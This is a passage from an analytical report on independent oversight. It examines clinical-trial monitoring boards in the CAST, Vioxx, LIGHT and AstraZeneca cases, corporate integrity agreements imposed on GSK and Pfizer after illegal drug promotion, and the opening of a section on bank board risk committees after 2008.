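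Publication adds some pressure. Sponsors should generally make results public once a trial is over, according to the ICH guideline. Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers reporting randomised trials should explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines. Readers can then ask why a trial continued past its stopping threshold or stopped before reaching it. But this comes too late for the participants, and researchers can explain the stopping rule without mentioning that the board and the sponsor disagreed.

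Sponsors also have a more ordinary reason to comply with the board, because they are blinded and have not seen most of the data. A manager who thinks the board is wrong has to overrule experts who have seen it. By contrast, the manager at Davis-Besse who received a critical report could at least claim to know the plant better than the reviewers did.

The same secrecy weakens the board in a dispute with the sponsor. Unlike Little Harbor at Millstone, a monitoring board normally reports only to the sponsor or its steering committee, and its members have promised not to reveal the results. A board that loses the dispute has no automatic way to appeal to someone who can overrule the sponsor, which has caused problems in several trials.

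## Clinical trials that tested their monitoring boards

### Heart drugs that raised deaths

Many heart attack survivors develop extra heartbeats. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, assuming that this would reduce sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in June 1987, tested that assumption.

Each patient first tried the drugs openly, and only those who responded entered the randomised comparison, according to the trial's registry entry on Veeva, so the drugs were already having the effect doctors prescribed them for. But in April 1989, on the monitoring board's advice, the trial stopped two of its three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because more people were dying on them than on the placebo. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients taking either drug had died after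 an average of 10 months (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5 per cent).

A difference of 37 deaths between the two groups, out of 89 in total, is about 3.9 standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Two-thirds of the deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, so a doctor who lost one such patient would naturally have blamed the disease. Testing of the third drug, moricizine, continued until August 1991, when it was also stopped early because of excess deaths.

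The board could protect only the people in its own trial. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives a rough estimate of 50,000 premature deaths a year from this class of drugs in the United States during the 1980s. It also describes an early unpublished trial in which nine people died on the drug and one on the placebo. Doctors may since have applied CAST's warning too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, from 2025, argues that treatment guidelines extended it to people with other kinds of heart disease, whom CAST had not studied.

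### The Vioxx board's decision to continue

Merck began the VIGOR trial in January 1999 to find out whether its painkiller Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. About 4,000 patients took each drug. According to *Timeline* (2007), a chronology of the Vioxx affair, the trial's monitoring board learned in October 1999 that patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcers and less bleeding, and in November that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen.

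The minutes of that meeting describe the trends as "disconcerting" but the number of events as small. The board voted to continue the trial and meet again in a month. In December the risk on Vioxx was still twice as high. The board again voted to continue, but told Merck to prepare a plan for analysing the heart results before the study ended.

A gap of 38 in 120 events is about 3.5 standard errors. That would pass the Haybittle–Peto threshold for declaring a benefit early, and boards usually accept weaker evidence of harm. The comparison needs some caution, because it combines deaths with various heart problems and nobody had yet planned how to analyse them.

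The board later explained that it couldn't tell whether Vioxx was causing heart problems or naproxen was preventing them, as low-dose aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not settle the question. Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University objected that there was no evidence that naproxen protected the heart, according to *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a blog post that quotes an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR at length. The board's explanation was also a weaker reason to continue than it sounds, because either way, patients assigned to Vioxx were having more heart trouble than they would have had on naproxen. They also had fewer ulcers and bleeds, but that benefit would hardly equal the harm if the extra heart events included deaths.

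The board may also have lacked the right expertise. A posted reply to the article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, written in defence of Merck, describes the board's members as highly qualified rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician. Those specialties suited a trial about stomach problems in arthritis patients, but the list includes no heart specialist.

### The cut-off date and the chair's ties to Merck

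Merck proposed waiting to analyse the heart results until they could be combined with results from other studies. The board's chair, Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist at a Boston hospital, insisted on analysing them straight away. In February 2000 he and Merck agreed to analyse heart problems reported by 10 February, at least a month before the last patient would leave the study.

That date excluded three of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group, and the article reporting the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November also omitted them. NPR reported that Merck proposed the date and Weinblatt accepted it. But Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of all the major drugs of this type, told Pharm Exec that the board set it. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, published an "Expression of Concern" about the missing cases in December 2005. They had assumed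 the three attacks happened too late for the authors to know about them, until they saw a Merck memo, written four months before publication, that mentioned them.

The authors answered that they had followed a cut-off date set in advance. The editors replied that someone appeared to have chosen the date shortly before the trial ended, and that the study counted stomach problems for a month longer. The editors were right to object, because regardless of who chose the dates or why, the extra month could add to the evidence of Vioxx's benefit but not of its harm.

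Weinblatt also had financial ties to Merck. On 7 February 2000 he filled in a disclosure form stating that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock. Eight days later he agreed to join a Merck advisory board on Vioxx, for which he would receive $60,000 for 12 days' work over two years. He signed the contract on 6 March, while some trial patients were still taking their drugs. He told NPR that he had always used his independent medical judgement and that there was no conflict because the monitoring board had finished its task.

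Another member, David Bjorkman, first told NPR that he had not given talks for Merck while on the board, then found from his records that he had done so in the summer of 1999. A Merck employee sat through all the board's meetings, including the private discussions, and wrote the minutes. A Merck lawyer said her presence did not stifle debate.

Weinblatt pressed Merck for an analysis it was trying to postpone, but he settled the terms of that analysis in the same month that he accepted a contract from the company. None of this proves that money changed a vote, but a rule like Little Harbor's 12-month bar on further work at Millstone would have prohibited the advisory post.

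The board's votes probably did less harm than the incomplete article. The last patients left the trial around March 2000, so a halt in December 1999 would have spared them about three months of the drug, but doctors went on prescribing Vioxx for more than four years. Outside cardiologists could recheck the naproxen explanation only after the FDA put the full data online in February 2001, and that August they cast serious doubt on it. Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after the monitoring board of a later trial, which unlike the first had a placebo group, recommended stopping because of heart problems.

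By then, more than 80 million people had taken Vioxx, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (2026). The later trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. That rate would mean about 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes worldwide. The true figure is probably lower, since many people must have taken the drug for less time than the trial's patients.

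### How LIGHT lost its secrecy

The sponsor of the LIGHT trial, Orexigen Therapeutics, created a different problem for the trial's board by publishing results it should have kept secret. Orexigen ran the trial to check whether its obesity drug Contrave, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion, was safe for the heart. The company enrolled 8,910 people at increased risk of heart disease and planned to treat them for two to four years.

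The interim results were hard to keep secret because Orexigen also needed them for its application to sell Contrave. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014 partly on interim data from LIGHT, and required more research on heart risks afterwards, according to *The history of the pharmacotherapy of obesity* (2025). When an application relies on unfinished results, people outside the monitoring board have to see them. Once a company knows that the results are favourable, only its own restraint keeps them secret, and its investors and customers would like to hear them. Orexigen made the results public when only a quarter of the expected heart attacks, strokes and similar events had happened.

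The results looked excellent, with 59 events on the placebo and 35 on Contrave, a reduction in risk of about 41 per cent. *Pharmacologic Treatment of Obesity in adults and its impact on comorbidities* reports that the academics who led the trial then recommended ending it, and that the company agreed. A patient who reads that a drug may cut heart attacks by two-fifths has good reason to leave a trial in which she may be taking a placebo, particularly when her own doctor can prescribe the drug. Once patients leave for that reason, a difference between the groups could come from the drug or from differences in who stayed.

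By the time the trial had half its planned events, the advantage had almost gone. Subtracting the earlier counts from the later ones gives the middle row of this table:

| Heart events | Placebo | Contrave |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% of the planned total | 59 | 35 |
| Between 25% and 50% | 43 | 55 |
| Up to 50% of the planned total | 102 | 90 |

Between the two counts, the Contrave group had more events than the placebo group, but the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors and may well be chance. Contrave's early lead was 2.5 standard errors, nearly the same as the 62–38 split at the first look in the previous section's invented trial, which was to continue under its stopping rule. Contrave may help the heart a little, harm it a little or do nothing, and LIGHT can no longer show which. A board can keep its own members quiet, but it can't control what the sponsor announces.

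### The dispute over AstraZeneca's vaccine

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that the COVID-19 vaccine it had developed with the University of Oxford had shown 79 per cent efficacy in a large trial, mostly in the United States, meaning that it reduced the rate of illness by 79 per cent compared with a placebo (AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021)). That night the trial's monitoring board wrote to the company and government officials that the figure was "outdated and potentially misleading".

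The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a reprint of a *Washington Post* story based on the letter, describes weeks of argument between the board and the company. When the board first saw the 79 per cent figure, which used data up to 17 February, it judged the number unstable because too many possible cases were awaiting review. With data up to 16 March, efficacy was 75 per cent. The board agreed to release the March data to AstraZeneca but strongly recommended that the company first resolve 33 remaining possible cases, which could lower efficacy to 69 per cent, and AstraZeneca instead published the February figure.

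| Data used | Source of the figure | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| To 17 February 2021 | AstraZeneca's announcement of 22 March | 79% |
| To 16 March 2021 | The board's letter | 75%, possibly as low as 69% |
| Full primary analysis | AstraZeneca's announcement of 25 March | 76% |
| To 30 July 2021 | A later journal article on the same trial | 67% |

The 76 per cent figure was based on 190 cases of illness, 49 more than the first announcement had used (University of Oxford, 2021). This time the company had presented the results to the board (AstraZeneca, *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy*, 2021). *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine* reports a figure of 67 per cent over a longer period, so it does not show that the March estimates were wrong.

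Critics thought the board had overreacted to a difference of three points. Adrian Hill, one of the Oxford scientists behind the vaccine, called its behaviour extraordinary at a time when governments were trying to build confidence in vaccines. BloombergQuint reported that AstraZeneca's executives were stunned that nobody had raised the concern with them before the letter arrived. The company could also point out that it had planned the interim analysis in advance and had described it as interim.

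The board still had the stronger case. AstraZeneca knew that its monitors distrusted the February number and that a more recent one existed, but its announcement did not tell readers either fact. The final figure came out close to 79 per cent partly by luck, because 33 cases were still open when the company made the announcement. The board raised its concerns in a private letter. They became public because the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases issued a statement about them within hours, quoted in CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*, and because the letter leaked to newspapers.

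This board could bypass the sponsor because the National Institutes of Health, the parent body of that institute, had appointed its 11 members to oversee all the major COVID-19 vaccine trials that the US government supported. The members therefore owed their positions to the government, and they could write to officials already involved in the trial. A board that a company sets up for a single trial usually has neither advantage.

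### How common boards are, and how often sponsors overrule them

Most trials do not report having a board. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial plans, cites surveys that found boards in 29 per cent of plans approved between 2000 and 2003 in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, and in about 40 per cent of trials on the US government's public register. These shares may be about right for trials overall, but children's trials, for which the FDA suggests considering a board, are more worrying. Machado, Mainoli and colleagues (2023), in *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*, note that published reports of these trials seldom mention a board, although some boards may go unreported.

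Nobody seems to have counted how often sponsors overrule their boards. David DeMets, a statistician with nearly 50 years of experience on boards, told the *Washington Post* that sponsors rarely present results in a way that contradicts the board's reading. Stephen Evans of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine said that disagreements happen but usually stay private. If so, the public cases don't show how common disputes are.

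*Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, a December 2025 study of 13 charters, found that 12 had rules on members' conflicts of interest, mostly financial ones. Every charter made the board purely advisory. Three set a deadline for the sponsor or trial leaders to respond to the board's recommendations, and two provided for telling regulators about them.

Only two charters, both from publicly funded trials, covered disagreements between the board and the sponsor or the trial's leaders. One provided for an outside arbitrator. The other let the board disband if the differences were irreconcilable, which would remove from the trial the independent experts who knew why it might be dangerous. It also forbade members to announce what they had recommended or what the sponsor had decided.

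Thirteen charters are too few to represent the field, and charters were hard to get. The researchers asked the lead contacts of 18 published COVID-19 trials for theirs and received four. Three of the five commercial charters came from court records.

### Why trials that stop early exaggerate benefit

When a monitoring board recommends stopping a trial because the drug works, the results at that point usually overstate the drug's effect. Results fluctuate above and below the true effect as data come in, and the stopping rule takes effect only when they are high. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* calls this stopping at a "random high" and predicts that later trials of the same treatment will find a smaller effect.

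The boundaries in the previous section's invented trial show how large the distortion can be. The trial could stop at 100 deaths only if at least 73 were on the placebo and at most 27 on the drug, which would put the estimated reduction in deaths at 63 per cent or more. If the true reduction is 25 per cent, the expected split is 57 to 43, and the trial has roughly one chance in a thousand of stopping at 100 deaths. If it does stop there, its published estimate will be more than double the true reduction. At 300 deaths the boundary corresponds to a reduction of only 27 per cent, so a trial that stops there need not exaggerate much.

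Real trials fit this pattern. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises a review by Montori and colleagues of 143 trials that stopped early for benefit. Half had stopped after 66 or fewer events, and the median reduction in risk was 47 per cent, which few treatments achieve. Trials with fewer events reported larger effects. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* notes that the same research group found that such trials were becoming more common and that their reports often left out important details of the decision to stop.

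The size of the exaggeration also depends on how many drugs really work that well. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials, assuming that only 1 per cent of drugs are as effective as the blood thinner warfarin. If large benefits are that rare, a spectacular interim result is more likely to come from a modestly effective drug that did well by chance than from a highly effective one.

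Stopping early can still be right. The drug in the example works, and more patients in the placebo group would have died while researchers refined the estimate. The bias also affects only the trials that stop early, because when a drug has an unlucky start, its trial continues and the results have time to recover. But a doctor weighing a drug's side effects against a benefit of 63 per cent will make a different choice from one who knows that the benefit is 25 per cent. A board does better to wait for a few hundred events if it ethically can. If it had to stop the trial sooner, readers should discount the estimated benefit.

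### Whether reputation keeps members honest

Critics of monitoring boards usually object that sponsors choose and pay the members. Defenders usually reply that the members are senior doctors and statisticians who value their reputations far more than a fee and would be ruined if they hid a danger to patients. The VIGOR trial provides some evidence for both views, because Weinblatt argued with the company that had appointed him but also held its stock and accepted a contract from it.

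Concern for their reputation keeps people accountable only when others can see what they did. Monitoring boards often never publish their reasoning, even after the trial. The public learned how the VIGOR board had voted more than six years later, after lawsuits and a journalistic investigation. Meanwhile, the people best placed to judge a member's work are the sponsor and the other members, who also influence who gets the next invitation. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* drew on interviews with 22 board members. Many described recruitment as somewhat exclusive, and only one had received training specific to the role. In such a small circle, being known as difficult may hurt a member more than being known as agreeable.

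The reply would be more convincing if a board's closed minutes and each member's earnings from the sponsor became public after the trial ended. The results would no longer need protecting by then, and colleagues could judge whether the board had been careful.

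## Corporate integrity agreements and outside reviewers at drug companies

A monitoring board's work ends with the clinical trial, and other overseers watch how a company sells the finished drug. In the United States, a drug company that settles allegations of fraud or illegal promotion often signs a corporate integrity agreement, a contract that commits it to about five years of outside review. The reviewers mostly check marketing, pricing and billing, and do not judge whether a drug is safe.

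### The bargain

The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) polices fraud against federal health programmes, chiefly Medicare (for older people) and Medicaid (for people on low incomes). It can exclude a company from these programmes for defrauding them. Under a corporate integrity agreement, the company accepts a list of duties and HHS OIG agrees in exchange not to seek its exclusion, as HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs* explain. The company typically settles without admitting liability.

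According to HHS OIG's *About Corporate Integrity Agreements*, a company's usual duties include hiring a compliance officer, training staff and setting up a confidential channel for complaints. The company must also hire an independent review organization, an outside firm that tests whether the company is meeting its obligations.

Good performance does not normally shorten the five-year term, because the inspector general expects full compliance anyway. A fixed term also means nobody has to ask the reviewer whether the oversight should end, which was an awkward question at Millstone.

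### Why exclusion is a strong threat but a rare one

Federal health care programmes do not pay for anything that an excluded company or person furnishes, orders or prescribes, according to McDonald Hopkins' *OIG updates criteria for exclusion from federal health care programs*. National Law Review's *Yellow Card or Red Card*, which discussed the inspector general's 2016 policy, put Medicare and Medicaid at nearly 40 per cent of US health spending, so few drug companies could do without the two programmes.

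Excluding a large drug company would stop Medicare from paying for everything it makes, including drugs with no good substitute. Patients would bear much of the punishment for what the company's sales department did. Both the inspector general and the company's lawyers know this, so the threat of exclusion is less believable for a company with many important drugs.

The 2016 policy starts from a presumption of exclusion, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *OIG Releases Revised Policy Statement on Exclusion Authority*. A company can usually avoid exclusion by signing a corporate integrity agreement. Epstein Becker Green's *OIG Issues New Guidance on Its Evaluation Process and Non-Binding Criteria* says that exclusion is often unnecessary if a company accepts suitable obligations, and that the inspector general reserves it for those who pose the highest risk.

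The inspector general has excluded small parties that broke their agreements. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement* records a six-year exclusion in 2015 for Todd Roberts and his physical therapy practice. In January 2021, the office excluded Grace and Theophilus Egbujor for five years. HHS OIG reports that their reviewer had found overpayments, which they did not repay, and that they then failed to pay $1,322,500 in penalties, even after an appeals board upheld the penalties. The reviewer's findings had consequences in that case, but few patients depend on a business that small.

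A company can refuse to sign a corporate integrity agreement. For settlements completed since October 2018, the inspector general has publicly listed companies that refuse as high risk, according to HHS OIG's *Fraud Risk Indicator*. The office still keeps a list of companies under "heightened scrutiny", and HHS OIG's *What's New Archive* shows an update to the entry for Aesculap Implant Systems in December 2025. Being listed is embarrassing but far milder than exclusion.

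The inspector general still seeks agreements, though not in every fraud case. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements* page shows that an agreement with Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory-testing company, took effect on 5 November 2026. Negril Incorporated had refused one in September. Quest is a large company, and its decision to sign suggests that the threat still has some effect.

### What GlaxoSmithKline's managers had to do

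In 2012 the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) pleaded guilty to three misdemeanours and agreed to pay a $1 billion criminal fine and $2 billion in civil settlements. The government alleged, among other things, that GSK had promoted five drugs, including the antidepressant Paxil, for uses the FDA had not approved. Doctors may prescribe drugs for such "off-label" uses, but drug companies may not promote those uses.

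The *Corporate Integrity Agreement* between GSK and the HHS Office of Inspector General required GSK to have a compliance officer who belonged to senior management and reported to the board at least quarterly. The officer could not be, or work under, the general counsel or the chief financial officer. This rule is sensible because the general counsel has to defend the company and may prefer that nobody write a problem down.

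Every year the board had to pass a resolution, signed by each director, stating that the board had made a "reasonable inquiry" and that, to the best of its knowledge, GSK had an effective compliance programme. If the directors could not say so, they had to explain why and describe what they were doing about it. The president of GSK, the heads of its US business units and several other executives had to sign similar statements about their own areas, acknowledging that the US government would rely on them.

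The phrase "to the best of its knowledge" lets a director who asks few questions sign honestly. But a personal signature gives directors and executives a reason to ask more, and makes it harder for them to argue later that compliance was somebody else's job.

The agreement also barred GSK from rewarding or disciplining sales representatives according to how much they sold in their own territories, which was already GSK's policy. It required GSK to be able to recover up to three years of bonuses and share awards from an executive involved in significant misconduct. The trade magazine MM&M reports that the government had not used this tool before. The recovery rule covered GSK's top executive team and senior US vice-presidents, including those who had since left. Executives could also lose pay if they should have known about repeated misconduct by their subordinates.

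Recovering pay addresses the incentive problem more directly than another layer of review would, because a manager who earns a bonus from illegal sales can lose it later. To make recovery easier, GSK had to hold back 10 per cent of each covered executive's annual bonus for three years, or 25 per cent for the top team.

The weak point was that a committee of GSK's own senior executives decided whether misconduct had occurred and how much to recover, although the board had to ratify decisions about the top executive team. A federal agency could start the process, and the inspector general received a yearly summary of the committee's decisions, but the agreement gave neither the power to order a repayment.

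### What the outside reviewer checked

GSK's reviewer did two kinds of work. In a systems review, it examined the company's policies and controls in 15 areas, from free samples to the authorship of journal articles. It did this for 2013 and 2016, and for any other year in which GSK materially changed those policies. In a transactions review, it tested whether staff had followed the policies in particular cases. The samples for each year from 2013 to 2017 were:

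| Subject | Sample | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' questions to GSK about its drugs | 50 questions | Was the record complete, and how did GSK follow up any suspicion of off-label promotion? |
| Lists of doctors for sales staff to visit | 50 doctors or institutions per list | Did GSK follow its own criteria for the list? |
| Free drug samples | 50 deliveries per drug | Did the recipient's specialty fit the drug's approved uses? |
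| Payments to doctors | Up to 50 doctors or related institutions | Did documents support the payments? |
| Research on drugs already on sale | 40 projects | Did GSK approve the work properly and keep sales staff out of it? |
| Publications from that research | 60 publications | Did GSK post results on time and follow its rules on authorship? |

Samples of this size catch common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If one in 50 deliveries of drug samples went to a doctor with the wrong specialty, a random sample of 50 deliveries would include none of them about 36 per cent of the time. A company that makes thousands of deliveries could therefore have dozens of improper ones without the review finding any.

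The test of doctors' questions has a more serious weakness. A sales representative who wants to promote an off-label use can prompt a doctor to ask about it, and the company can then answer what looks like an unsolicited question. The agreement required 40 of the 50 questions in the sample to be ones that GSK's compliance staff had already investigated. For the other ten, the reviewer only had to check that the database entry was complete. The reviewer could therefore learn a lot about how GSK handled questions it found suspicious, but little about suspicious questions it had missed.

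GSK's staff could also gather the documents and arrange the interviews for the systems review, and the reviewer did not have to repeat that work. This saves money, but it makes the reviewer depend on insiders, and the same dependence misled the reviewers at Davis-Besse.

The inspector general's power to choose some of what was reviewed partly made up for this. It could select the 50 doctors whose payments the reviewer would check, and from 2013 it could add as many as three subjects a year. GSK therefore could not know from the contract everything the reviewer would examine. GSK could ask to use its internal audits in place of the reviewer's work on the extra subjects, but the inspector general could refuse. If the inspector general agreed, the reviewer still had to recheck at least a fifth of the items.

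GSK's own compliance staff did the closest observation. They had to spend at least 50 full days accompanying sales and other field staff in the first reporting period and 25 in each later one. Representatives presumably stick to the approved script when a monitor is in the room, so attending 75 to 150 promotional talks a period may have revealed more, at least when the speaker didn't know a monitor was in the audience.

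### How little of this concerns drug safety

None of the reviewer's tasks required it to decide whether a GSK drug was dangerous, though some came close. GSK's settlement also covered its failure to report safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia to the FDA, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK’s Deal With DoJ Is Fourth In Eight Years; Exec Liability Uncertain* (2011). The reviewer checked whether GSK posted study results on time, which could make such data harder to hide, but this did not involve assessing the results.

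The agreement also had an appendix on manufacturing, which followed an earlier settlement over GSK's factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico. On the FDA's advice, the inspector general could order GSK to recall a drug, and GSK would owe $10,000 per affected batch for each day it delayed. The FDA supplied the technical judgement, and the outside reviewer's contract did not cover the factories.

Policing promotion protects patients indirectly. Pfizer promoted its painkiller Bextra for uses that the FDA had declined to approve because of safety concerns, PsychiatryOnline reports, and the drug left the market in 2005 after evidence of serious heart and skin reactions. A reviewer who stopped that promotion would have spared some patients the risk, even without studying the drug.

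Reviewers at hospitals and clinics spend much of their time checking bills. Under most recent agreements, they examine a random sample of 100 paid claims. If the provider can't find the records for a claim, the reviewer must count the whole payment as an error and may not substitute another claim. A provider therefore gains nothing by losing a damaging file. Overseers in other fields could adopt the same rule.

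A separate type of agreement comes closer to safety oversight. When the alleged fraud has affected patient care, the inspector general can require that independent quality experts review the care and the provider's ability to detect and correct problems.

### How the reviewer stays independent of the company that pays it

GSK chose and paid its reviewer. The inspector general does not recommend firms, but it had 30 days to reject GSK's choice. This was a somewhat looser check than at Millstone, where the NRC approved the overseer. GSK had to list every current and past contract with the firm to help the inspector general decide.

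The reviewer had to meet GAO's US government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book. HHS OIG's *Frequently Asked Questions Related to IRO Independence* draws two main rules from them: a reviewer must not audit its own work or make management decisions for the company. For example, a firm that answers the company's complaints hotline can still be its reviewer, but one that decides which complaints to pass on probably can't. Assigning separate staff to the two jobs does not remove the conflict.

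The inspector general updated this advice in 2016. Hall Render's *OIG Releases Updated Guidance on IRO Independence in CIA Reviews* (2016) lists services likely to compromise a reviewer's independence, including designing the company's billing software, running its internal audits and advising it on matters covered by the agreement.

These rules do more to prevent a reviewer from checking its own work than to limit its financial ties to the company. The earlier guidance says a company's financial auditor can probably also be its reviewer, because the two jobs seldom overlap. The work does seldom overlap, but an accounting firm that earns far more from the audit than from the review has a reason not to upset the client. GSK's agreement also set no waiting period before the reviewer could take other work from the company, whereas Little Harbor's contract set one of 12 months.

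In each report the reviewer had to certify that it had evaluated its own independence and was in fact independent. Such a certificate is weak evidence by itself. The inspector general's other powers mattered more:

- It could make GSK replace the reviewer within 60 days if it doubted the firm's independence, skill or performance.
- If GSK dismissed the reviewer, it had to explain why within 30 days, so it could not quietly get rid of a critic.
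- The inspector general could redo a review that it thought was wrong, and GSK would pay the reasonable cost.
- It could demand the reviewer's working papers, including drafts that the firm and GSK had exchanged.

Access to drafts is an unusually good safeguard. Unlike Little Harbor's reports at Millstone, the reviewer's reports reached the regulator through the company, so the company could argue for softer wording. The drafts would show what had changed, provided the reviewer had initially put its criticism in writing.

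The Justice Department's version of the outside reviewer is the corporate monitor. A company may accept one as part of a guilty plea or an agreement that defers prosecution. The company pays the monitor, who also reports to prosecutors, and they can return to court if the company violates the terms. For a large company, the threat of going back to court may be more believable than the threat of exclusion.

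GSK's plea agreement required the company to report regularly to prosecutors on its compliance, and required its board and US president to review the compliance programme every year, according to *GSK $3 Billion Settlement Reflects Continued Expansion in Scope* (2012), by the law firm Debevoise. Debevoise called the prosecutors' direct role potentially "troubling". The arrangement gave a second agency the power to react, but the reports came from GSK itself, so it added less independent information than a monitor would have.

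### Reporting violations and paying for them

GSK had 30 days to tell the inspector general about a "reportable event", such as a matter that a reasonable person would consider a probable violation of the rules on promotion. But the 30 days began only once GSK had investigated and decided that one had occurred. A trial sponsor's duty to report harms to the FDA has a similar gap.

The agreement set penalties for most failures in advance. GSK would owe $2,500 for each day without a compliance officer, an outside reviewer or an annual report that was due, and $5,000 for each false certification. A whole year without a reviewer would cost $912,500, about 0.03 per cent of what GSK had just agreed to pay, so for a company of its size the penalties serve more as reminders than as deterrents.

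The most serious penalty was exclusion, which the inspector general could seek for a "material breach". Such breaches included failing to use a reviewer, failing to report and correct a reportable event, and repeated or flagrant violations. GSK would then have 30 days to fix the problem, or to show that it had started to fix it and had a reasonable timetable for finishing. After that it could ask for a hearing, and exclusion would take effect only if an administrative judge or an appeals board agreed.

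These steps are fair to a company facing such a severe penalty. But there is a wide gap between a penalty of $2,500 a day and the loss of all federal business. A penalty tied to the company's sales would be easier to impose than exclusion and harder to ignore than the daily penalties.

### Pfizer's second agreement

Pfizer signed a corporate integrity agreement in May 2004, when it paid $430 million to settle a case over the illegal promotion of its epilepsy drug Neurontin. It signed another five years later. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2009) states that Pfizer still owes the final annual report under the first agreement.

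The 2009 settlement cost $2.3 billion, including a $1.3 billion criminal penalty over Bextra, according to Pfizer. A subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company, pleaded guilty, so Pfizer itself was not convicted. International Business Times' *Pfizer to pay $2.3 billion, agrees to criminal plea* reports that Pfizer said most of the alleged misconduct took place in or before 2005, but some was as recent as 2007. By then the first agreement had been in force for well over two years.

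John Kopchinski, a Pfizer sales representative, filed a lawsuit in 2003 that led to the Bextra investigation, according to ABC News' *Pfizer fined $2.3 billion for illegal marketing in off-label drug case*. His lawyer said Pfizer fired him for it. Kopchinski expected to receive more than $51.5 million of the settlement under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. It isn't surprising that an insider found the problem before an outside reviewer did, because a sales representative hears what managers tell the sales force every day, while a reviewer sees a few dozen records a year.

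POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste and corruption, asks in *Big Penalties for Big Pharma* whether such settlements are just another cost of doing business. The question is fair for Neurontin, whose $430 million settlement came to about a fifth of the drug's off-label revenue in 2002. Prosecutors calculated that revenue at $2.12 billion, according to The Day's *Pfizer, other drug makers have history of breaking FDA rules*. Doctors would have written some of those prescriptions without any illegal promotion, and not all of the revenue was profit, but the illegal promotion may still have made money.

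The second settlement, in 2009, was much harsher. The Bextra penalty alone equalled the drug's entire sales for 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials*, federal authorities and legal experts said the penalties were so large because Pfizer had settled similar charges in 2004 and promised to stop. The first agreement therefore made the next offence more expensive, but the inspector general still accepted another five-year promise from Pfizer instead of excluding the company.

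### What repeat offences can and can't prove

Federal authorities counted Pfizer's 2009 settlement as the company's fourth over unlawful marketing in a decade, and Pink Sheet counted GSK's settlement as its fourth with the Justice Department in eight years. Repeat settlements like these should be rare if integrity agreements reliably changed how companies behave.

Defenders can reply that an agreement makes the authorities more likely to discover violations. Suppose a company commits ten violations in five years and the authorities discover two. An agreement then halves violations to five, but hotlines, reviews and reporting duties raise the chance of discovery from 20 to 60 per cent. The authorities now discover three, so the company's record looks worse even though it commits fewer violations. At Millstone, complaints to the company also rose as conditions improved.

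This is a good argument in general, but it doesn't explain the Bextra case, which grew out of a lawsuit filed before Pfizer signed the 2004 agreement. The timing also weakens the case against the agreement, because much of the misconduct had already happened by then. The conduct from 2007 is the best evidence that the agreement failed, though it seems to have been a small part of the total.

Nobody knows what Pfizer or GSK would have done without an agreement. Companies that sign one have already faced serious allegations, so they would probably reoffend more often than other companies even if the agreements helped. Comparing them with companies that refused to sign would be little better, because those companies may differ in other ways. Much of GSK's agreement also described programmes that the company already had. A spokesman told Compliance Week that GSK had voluntarily adopted one provision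 in July 2010, two years before the settlement. Even a clear improvement would therefore be hard to attribute to the agreement.

The reviewers' results would be better evidence than a count of settlements. GSK's reviewer drew much the same samples every year from 2013 to 2017, so a falling error rate would suggest the company was improving, whether or not anyone blew the whistle. GSK had to send those results to the inspector general, but the agreement did not require either to publish them. Outsiders can request them under freedom-of-information law, but GSK could ask the government to withhold parts as trade secrets. If the inspector general published the yearly error rates for every company under an agreement, researchers could start to find out whether the reviews work.

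## Board risk committees required of banks after 2008

US, British and EU rules require large banks to have a standing board risk committee, whatever their record, whereas a drug company usually gets an outside reviewer only after the government has accused it of wrongdoing. Most of the bank rules followed the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued banks whose boards had often failed to question the risks their executives were taking.

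### What the Walker Review found

In February 2009 the British prime minister asked David Walker, a senior banker, to examine how bank boards had performed. Walker's *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (November 2009) points out that shareholders can lose only what they invested when a large bank fails, whereas the crisis had left taxpayers with what was in effect unlimited liability.

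Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets, funded by £4 billion from shareholders and £96 billion of deposits and other borrowing. If the assets lose 10 per cent of their value, the shareholders lose their £4 billion and somebody else bears the other £6 billion. Directors who think only of shareholders will therefore accept more risk than is good for everyone else.

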